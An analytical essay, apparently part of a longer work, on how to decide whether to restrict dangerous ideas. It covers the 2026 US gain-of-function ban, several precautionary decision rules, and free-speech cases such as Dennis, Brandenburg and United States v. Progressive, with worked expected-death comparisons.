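In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new properties that make it more harmful. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, turned the suspension into a permanent ban and replaced the rules introduced between 2012 and 2024. NIH, in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research.

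The ban covers experiments that could seriously harm society and that are meant to produce, or have a substantial risk of producing, any of seven results. These include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct one. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms. The possible harms include "an information hazard", so what people might learn from an experiment can be a reason not to fund it.

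If an experiment only might have one of these results, a new independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. The policy does not require review when experts think the result is technically possible but highly unlikely. This exemption works like a threshold for ignoring small probabilities, except that it applies to the probability of the experiment's result rather than the probability of a catastrophe. An experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a virus that could kill everyone would presumably not need review, despite its 8,000 expected deaths.

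The ban applies only to federal funding, and extending it to private research would require further action, including new legislation. It generally still allows purely computational work, such as designing an organism with software. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research* (2026) reported that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, which would allow them until mid-January 2027. The 2025 suspensions remain in force until the guidance and the review body are in place.

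The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy defines the banned research so broadly that it will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Some people who wanted stricter rules were also unhappy. Lipsitch said the policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026). Gigi Gronvall, a co-author of *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, thought the policy was meant to discourage all research into infectious disease.

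The same article says 40 projects suspended in 2025 are still on hold, and about half of them concern tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so a tuberculosis accident is much less likely to start a pandemic than an accident with a new flu. For the tuberculosis projects, H is probably far smaller than the figures Lipsitch and Inglesby used, while the benefit lost by suspending them could be large.

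## Rules used in place of the calculation

Officials who apply the American ban on dangerous gain-of-function research check each experiment against a list of results, without having to estimate how many people it would kill on average. A rule like this is attractive when experts cannot agree on the numbers, as Fouchier and his critics could not. But a rule can do worse than a rough calculation, so people who propose one need to explain why theirs wouldn't.

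### Avoiding the worst case

Precautionary principles are rules for acting against a possible danger before anyone has proved it is real. The most quoted version, in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, states that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Someone who maximises expected utility could accept this rule, just as Bernoulli's merchant insured his cargo without being certain that the ship would sink.

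A more demanding version uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin gives absurd results when applied generally. In an example from the economist John Harsanyi, someone in New York with a terrible job gets an offer of a wonderful one in Chicago. Under maximin, they should turn it down because the plane to Chicago might crash.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, he thinks maximin is reasonable when four conditions hold:

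- nobody knows the probabilities, or the estimates are very insecure
- the people deciding care relatively little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees
- the other options could have unacceptable outcomes
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic

The job in Chicago fails the first two conditions. A ban on making mirror bacteria comes close to meeting all four, since nobody has a reliable probability for the danger and the benefits look small. The bird flu experiments are a less clear case, because Fouchier and his critics disagreed about how much there was to gain.

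The first condition is a matter of degree. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson distinguishes dangers whose probability we can calculate, such as an asteroid impact, from those where we can only make comparisons. Some economists, for example, put the chance of a climate catastrophe at 10% or more but give no exact figure. He thinks experts' figures for advanced AI are only guesses. For cases like climate catastrophe, one approach is to calculate each option's expected utility at every probability in the range, then choose the option whose lowest result is highest. If an editor puts the chance that an idea leads to catastrophe between one in a trillion and one in 100,000, this usually amounts to assuming one in 100,000.

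Gardiner's fourth condition excludes the letter about 10⁴⁰ tortured people. The philosopher Hopster likewise writes that we should not take precautions against "any dreamed-up catastrophe, however fanciful". This seems to rely on probability again, because the obvious reason to call the letter fanciful is that it is unlikely to be true. David Resnik, another defender of precaution, replies that plausibility is a separate test from probability. He counts a threat as plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a precedent or a close analogy, even if it will almost certainly never happen.

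The philosopher Greg Bognar thinks Gardiner's rule is unnecessary. He argues that when we have no idea how likely the outcomes are, we could treat them as equally likely and maximise expected utility, which would give the same answers wherever Gardiner's conditions hold. The objection in the encyclopedia is that this creates an illusion of control by treating unknown dangers as if their odds were known, as they are in a casino. The objection seems right, because knowing nothing about a new idea is no reason to conclude that it has an even chance of killing everyone.

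Maximin also has a weakness as a rule for dangerous ideas, because it can rule out an action that might prevent harm. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a lake that seems to be dying. Adding a chemical might save it, but the lake might also recover without help, or die whatever anyone does. The chemical would harm animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake scores −12 and the harm to the animals −5, the worst result of adding the chemical is −17 and the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so under maximin people should do nothing.

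Restricting an idea is often like treating the lake. If restriction removes only half the risk, its worst outcome is still that everyone dies, after society has also borne the burdens of the restriction. Maximin supports restriction only if it removes the danger completely.

A rule called minimax regret gives the opposite result, so "play it safe" is ambiguous. It measures how much worse each option could turn out than the best alternative, and picks the option for which that loss is smallest. Someone who treats the lake in vain regrets a loss of 5, while someone who could have saved the lake and didn't regrets a loss of 7, so the rule favours treating it. Likewise, an editor who restricts a harmless idea might regret ten deaths, but one who publishes a harmful idea might regret eight billion. Minimax regret therefore favours restriction however improbable the catastrophe is.

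### The ruin argument

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a strict rule for a small class of dangers. They call a loss "ruin" if nobody can recover from it, as when a gambler has nothing left to bet. If an action might ruin humanity or all life on Earth, they think we should not take it unless we are nearly certain it is safe, whatever its benefits.

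Taleb and colleagues argue mainly that small risks add up, as they would if a million editors each ignored a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Each risk looks reasonable by itself, and whatever justified the last one will also justify the next. They conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

The arithmetic is a good reason to judge a policy rather than a single decision, but the conclusion is too strong, because ruin becomes certain only if the risks don't shrink quickly enough. If each risk were half the size of the one before, starting at 1 in 10,000, the chance of ruin would never exceed 2 in 10,000, however many risks people took.

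Eventual ruin may also be certain whatever we do. If an asteroid kills everyone about once in 100 million years and nobody can stop it, humanity will last about 100 million years on average. Publishing an idea with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would take about 100 years off that average. That would be a terrible loss, but we can compare it with what the idea might achieve. An idea for deflecting asteroids could easily be worth the risk.

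Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin lasts forever, so the harm, H, is infinite and outweighs any finite benefit. An infinite H causes the same problem as Pascal's wager when publishing and withholding both carry some of the risk. Stefánsson quotes the philosopher John Broome's answer that we are "a finite species living on a finite planet", so there must be a limit to how bad anything that happens here can be.

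A third argument is that greater uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more likely. Taleb and colleagues therefore think that people who distrust climate models should worry more, though such people often conclude that there is less to worry about. Suppose some quantity follows a bell curve, and disaster strikes if it is more than five standard deviations above the average. The chance is about 1 in 3.5 million. But if we are unsure of the spread and it turns out to be twice as wide, the chance of reaching the same level is about 1 in 160.

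This applies to a different kind of case from Karnofsky's view that noisy estimates deserve less weight, though the two seem to conflict. Karnofsky was asking how far to believe someone's claim about a huge effect, and an unsupported blog post is closer to that case. Taleb and colleagues start with a process that we know can have large effects, such as a new organism spreading on its own, and ask what follows from not understanding it well.

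They try to keep their rule narrow by applying it only to harm that can spread through a whole connected system. They think people can weigh the costs and benefits of a few nuclear power stations in the usual way, because an accident would be local and scientists have studied the risks extensively. Genetically modified crops fall under the rule, in their view, because the plants can spread and crossbreed with wild ones. They also treat some natural risks as practically zero, since the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. Under this rule, most dangerous ideas would not count as threats of ruin, but a recipe for a highly contagious and lethal virus might.

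### Risks on both sides

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong precautionary principles forbid every option. If governments must regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, they must also refrain from regulating, because regulation has risks too. Cafe Hayek (2018), an economics blog, quotes his remark that "there are risks on all sides of social situations", and applies it to a dispute about drilling for oil in an Arctic wildlife refuge. Opponents of drilling can point to a tiny chance of disaster, but its supporters can answer that not drilling might also lead to one.

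The editors deciding whether to publish the bird flu papers faced the same problem. Publishing the mutations and withholding them both carried some risk of a pandemic, so a rule against risking catastrophe would have forbidden both.

The economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein has attacked a principle hardly anyone holds. Sunstein's objection depends on the assumptions that any risk at all triggers precaution and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, case studies of past hazards suggest that the two risks are usually unequal. Mirror bacteria are a good example, because it is hard to see how *not* making them could cause a global catastrophe.

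Sunstein also thinks that the weaker principles are trivial, since everyone already agrees that we needn't wait for absolute proof. Defenders can point to asbestos, which people kept using for years because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. The philosopher Daniel Steel argues that even a weak principle rules out decision methods that require precise probabilities and so lead to inaction whenever governments lack them.

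These replies show that precaution can be coherent, but an editor still has to compare the dangers of publishing with the dangers of withholding. Sunstein himself accepts a precautionary principle limited to catastrophes. Thalos (2009), in *There is no core to precaution*, doubts that any single rule could cover every sensible precaution and offers navigators' varied practices as a better guide than Gardiner's rule.

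### Putting catastrophe first

The philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches have a rule that always gives a comparison. Under this rule, one chooses the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and considers everything else only to break ties. They call this maximising lexical utility, because it works like alphabetical order in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

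As Stefánsson describes it in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, the rule gives each outcome two scores. The first is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't, so an option's expected first score is minus its probability of catastrophe. The second measures ordinary costs and benefits. An option with a better expected first score ranks higher, however bad its second score is.

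If publication has a probability p of causing a catastrophe and a probability q of preventing one, and restriction removes shares s and t of them, the rule is to restrict whenever

s·p > t·q

The comparison no longer includes the ordinary benefit B or the other costs C. The rule avoids Sunstein's paralysis because an editor can compare the two sides even when both options are risky. *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle* (Steel and Bartha 2023) extends the model to cases with several possible catastrophes. But under the rule, a difference of one in 10³⁰ between the two sides would justify giving up a cure for cancer, so the rule is at least as vulnerable as expected utility to the stranger in the pub.

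The rule satisfies all the usual axioms of expected utility except continuity, the condition that a small enough chance of a terrible outcome can be worth taking for a modest gain. Its defenders argue that a simple rule may lead to better decisions than a falsely precise calculation when probabilities and values are too vague, or when no realistic benefit would be large enough to justify the risk. They don't claim that no benefit could ever be worth any risk of catastrophe.

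Stefánsson's criticism begins with the line between catastrophes and other harms. Suppose a government is deciding whether to impose a lockdown during an epidemic, and counts 10,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. Its advisers agree that without a lockdown there will be at most 9,999, and that the economic gain from staying open is worth it. Then an unreliable expert predicts one more patient, making 10,000. Because there is some chance that he is right, no economic gain, however large, can now justify staying open.

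The government could leave the line between an acceptable result and a catastrophe vague, so that one extra patient never turns one into the other. But then it could approve a series of policies, each with one more patient than the last and an economic gain large enough to make up for it, until it reached a policy that is clearly catastrophic. The rule would rank the first policy above the last, so the government's preferences would form a cycle, like those of someone who accepts all the devil's trades and then wants the first ticket back. If it avoids this by refusing to choose in unclear cases, it is paralysed again.

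The first problem may seem less serious for human extinction, which has a sharper boundary. Stefánsson's example is the Large Hadron Collider. The biochemist Otto Rössler, one of those who warned about black holes, was almost certainly wrong, but nobody could be completely certain that he was. Under the lexical rule, if running the collider raised the chance of extinction at all, CERN should have abandoned it, whatever physicists stood to learn. If CERN instead ignored probabilities below a threshold, a second dissenting professor might raise its estimate from just below the threshold to just above, and CERN would again have to abandon the collider.

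Stefánsson accepts that, despite these problems, people with poor information may often do better by using the lexical rule than by attempting a full calculation. His examples show that applying the rule mechanically is most dangerous when restriction has large downsides and reduces the chance of catastrophe only slightly.

### Hand's formula

Courts have also had to choose between weighing the risk of harm and applying a fixed rule. In 1949 an American jury convicted leaders of the Communist Party of conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. The judge sentenced all but one to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

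Since 1919 the Supreme Court's test had allowed the government to punish speech that created a "clear and present danger" of a serious evil. According to the encyclopedia entry *Dennis v. United States*, prosecutors had offered no evidence of a present danger of revolution. Learned Hand, the appeal judge, therefore restated the test. He said courts should ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability", justifies the interference with free speech needed to avoid the danger.

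Hand's test is nearly the restriction inequality in words. The gravity of the evil is H, discounting it by its improbability means multiplying by p, and the interference with free speech is f·B + C. The share s is less explicit: Hand's wording implies that the restriction will avoid the danger, which amounts to setting s to 1, although it also limits the government to as much restriction as it needs.

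The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), upheld the convictions by six votes to two. Chief Justice Vinson's opinion, which three other justices joined, adopted Hand's formula. Vinson called the government's survival the "ultimate value of any society", because no other value is safe without it. He also rejected the revolution's chance of success as the test, because even an attempt that was certain to fail would do enough damage for Congress to prevent it. Counting the damage from a failed attempt lowers H, since a failed revolt is less bad than a successful one, but raises p.

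Vinson put no number on either. He cited the party's strict discipline, uprisings in other countries and tense relations with communist states. The trial judge had decided without the jury that the danger was sufficient.

Justice Douglas dissented. He said he would have had no doubts if the defendants had been teaching sabotage, assassination or the planting of bombs. Instead, he said, they had taught mainly from four books by Marx and Engels, Lenin, Stalin and the Soviet Communist Party, all of which could legally stay on library shelves. He found no evidence in the trial record that American communists had "even the slightest chance" of achieving their aims. He also thought open discussion had already destroyed communism as a political force in the United States. If so, prosecution removed very little risk, and s was close to zero.

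Douglas could have accepted Hand's formula and still voted to free the defendants, because he disagreed with Vinson about the numbers. The case therefore shows more about who applies the formula than about whether it is correct. When a country is frightened, its judges are likely to be frightened too, and a very large H lets them uphold a conviction without saying much about p. Hand may have had reservations too. The University of Baltimore's *Dennis v. United States* notes that he apparently still privately preferred an earlier approach that protected speech more.

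### Imminent and likely harm

Eighteen years later, in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader. A television crew had filmed him saying at a rally that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government continued to suppress white people. Ohio had convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform.

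The Court held that a state may not forbid people to advocate force or lawbreaking unless they aim to incite imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. It distinguished teaching that violence is justified from preparing a group to commit it. The justices did not overrule *Dennis*, saying it was consistent with this principle. Douglas disagreed, writing that *Dennis* had distorted the older test "beyond recognition". In his view, the threats in such cases had been "often loud but always puny".

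The word "likely" sets a minimum for p, however large H is. The test would protect a speech with a one-in-a-million chance of starting a nuclear war, even though the expected deaths might justify a ban under Hand's formula.

The reason for requiring imminence goes back to Justice Brandeis, who argued in 1927 that more speech is the remedy when there is time to expose a falsehood through discussion. In terms of the inequality, a ban prevents little additional harm if other people can talk an audience out of violence, but they have no time to do that when a mob is already outside someone's house.

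Counterargument works much better against opinions than against instructions. You can persuade people that a revolution is a bad idea, but arguing against a working recipe for a virus doesn't stop it from working. A recipe may also cause harm years after publication, when it is too late to withdraw it. Douglas's remark about bombs suggests that even a strong defender of free speech might treat technical information differently.

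### A hydrogen bomb in a magazine

A U.S. District Court faced this problem in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), when *The Progressive* wanted to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. On 9 March, the court temporarily blocked publication at the government's request. Later that month, Judge Robert Warren replaced the order with a preliminary injunction.

The First Amendment Encyclopedia reports that Warren thought a wrong decision against the magazine would seriously infringe cherished rights, but a wrong decision against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. Macmillan's *The Evolution of Censorship* quotes his point that the right to publish means nothing if everyone is dead.

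This is close to minimax regret. Warren compared the sizes of the two losses and said, in effect, that H was enormous and B small. He was probably right about both, but "could pave the way" does not give a probability, and the comparison also leaves out s.

The magazine's lawyers had evidence about s. In a talk recorded by the radio network MPR (1979), the editor said that a reporter for the *Milwaukee Sentinel* had spent a week in public libraries and then published an article on thermonuclear weapons. The reporter had no contact with the magazine. The court order prevented the editor from saying whether the article was accurate, but he thought it important enough to use in the appeal.

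Suppose *The Progressive*'s article had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a war that killed a billion people. That is 1,000 expected deaths, a strong reason to block publication if nobody else can work out the secret. If others can, and the injunction removes only a thousandth of the risk, it prevents one expected death. Other publications did print the information. The government then dropped its case, and the magazine published the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*.

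### Should judges do the sum?

The American judge Richard Posner defended Hand's approach and made it more precise. His formula allows a restriction when the value of the lost speech, plus the damage done by legal mistakes such as banning harmless speech by accident, is less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. He also discounted more distant harms, which makes imminence a matter of degree instead of a strict requirement. At 3% a year, a harm 50 years away counts for about 23% of its full size.

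Posner's version improves on Hand's by accounting for judges' errors. Its discount for delayed harm is more doubtful when the harm is extinction. A delay gives people time to prevent a catastrophe, which is a good reason to reduce p, but it is hard to see why a death in 50 years should matter less than one today.

Sunstein (2019), in *Does the Clear and Present Danger Test Survive Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, asks why American courts don't weigh costs and benefits for political speech, the way regulators do for pollution. He considers three explanations. The first is that costs and benefits are hard to measure, but judges could still weigh them informally. A better explanation is that officials are likely to be biased when they assess speech, though safeguards might reduce the bias. He finds the third most convincing: the strict test has few downsides, because the speech it protects has not turned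 out to be especially harmful.

On this account, the strict rule is justified because the rule itself passes a cost-benefit test. Sunstein thinks it probably passed in the United States from 1960 to 2001, but he is less sure that it passes today, partly because of terrorist recruitment.

But a good record is weak evidence about rare catastrophes. Even if protected speech had carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a global catastrophe each year, the chance of having none from 1960 to 2001 would have been about 96%. The argument from experience is strong for political speeches, whose usual harms are frequent enough to show up in 40 years, but much weaker for weapon designs.

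### Refusing the argument as a policy

An individual can adopt a fixed rule too. When someone argues that a tiny chance of a vast harm requires you to suppress an idea, you can refuse as a matter of policy, even if you can't find the mistake and your own calculation supports their conclusion. People already have such a policy toward strangers who promise to multiply their savings by a hundred. They occasionally turn down an honest offer, but they do better than they would by judging each offer on its merits.

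The case for such a rule depends on how often the calculations are wrong. Suppose a journal receives 10,000 papers, one of which has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, while the rest carry no such risk. The editor's calculations identify the dangerous paper but also wrongly flag 500 others. If restricting the dangerous paper halves its risk, and each restriction loses ten lives, then restricting all 501 papers prevents 4,000 expected deaths but loses 5,010 lives, so the editor would do better to ignore the calculations and publish everything.

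An editor who calculated perfectly would allow for false alarms and publish without needing the rule. Only one alarm in 501 is genuine, so restricting a paper that raises an alarm prevents about eight expected deaths, fewer than the ten lives it loses. But people often don't know their own error rate, or think the present case is an exception. A policy adopted in advance protects them from these mistakes, just as a strict rule about speech protects a country from decisions judges make out of fear.

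Different numbers can easily favor restriction. If ten of the 10,000 papers were dangerous, restricting every paper that raised an alarm would lose about 5,100 lives and prevent about 40,000 expected deaths, so refusing to consider arguments for restriction would be a serious mistake. The editor might also do better by rejecting only arguments that give no specific mechanism for others to check. If that reduced the false alarms from 500 to 20 and still caught the one dangerous paper, restriction would lose 210 lives and prevent 4,000 expected deaths.

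Unreliable calculations don't by themselves show which rule to adopt. Bartha and DesRoches cite the difficulty of the calculation as a reason to put catastrophe first, while others cite it as a reason to ignore all arguments from small chances of catastrophe. To choose between these rules, we need to know whether people more often exaggerate remote dangers or overlook them, which may differ between fields. For example, strange philosophical threats are easy to invent, but the designers of the Castle Bravo test overlooked a real danger.

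If there is no limit to how much a harm can count, a fixed refusal has the same weakness as a policy of ignoring threatening letters, and it needs the support of either a limit on how low utility can go or a probability below which risks are ignored. People who refuse may instead be more confident that the conclusion is wrong than that every step of the argument is right, as Yudkowsky was about the mugger.

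To be fair, the policy should also cover arguments that an idea has a tiny chance of saving the world.

### One idea under each rule

In both columns, an idea has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive, and a restriction would halve that chance. The restriction causes ten deaths in the first column, as in the original example, and 100,000 in the second.

| Rule | Restriction costs ten lives | Restriction costs 100,000 lives |
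|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, or Hand's formula | Restrict | Publish |
| Maximin with Gardiner's conditions | No clear answer | No clear answer |
| Never risk ruin (Taleb and colleagues) | Restrict | Restrict |
| Put catastrophe first (Bartha and DesRoches) | Restrict | Restrict |
| Require imminent and likely harm | Publish | Publish |
| Refuse all tiny-probability arguments | Publish | Publish |
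| Refuse only those without a checkable mechanism, then calculate | Restrict if there is one | Publish |

Gardiner's rule gives no clear answer because everyone might die under either option, so there is no safe minimum to protect. If the one-in-a-million figure is reliable, his first condition fails as well.

Under the two rules against risking catastrophe, we would sacrifice 100,000 people to prevent 4,000 expected deaths. Under the rules in the fifth and sixth rows, we would accept 4,000 expected deaths to save ten people. Both results look bad if we trust the estimate of one in a million, so anyone who defends any of these rules has to say that we shouldn't trust it.

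But a rough estimate can be enough. In the first column, the break-even probability is one in 400 million, so the estimate could be hundreds of times too high and restriction would still be better. In the second column, it is one in 40,000, so the estimate could be 20 times too low and publishing would still be better. A simple rule is more useful when the possible error is large enough to reverse the decision, as it was in the dispute over Fouchier's laboratory.

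A government and an author can also sensibly apply different rules to the same idea. A government that bans publication can send people to prison and may have its own reasons for wanting silence, so it should arguably have to prove more than a remote danger. An author who leaves a recipe out of a paper coerces nobody, and could support a strict legal test for censorship while still withholding material the test would let them publish.
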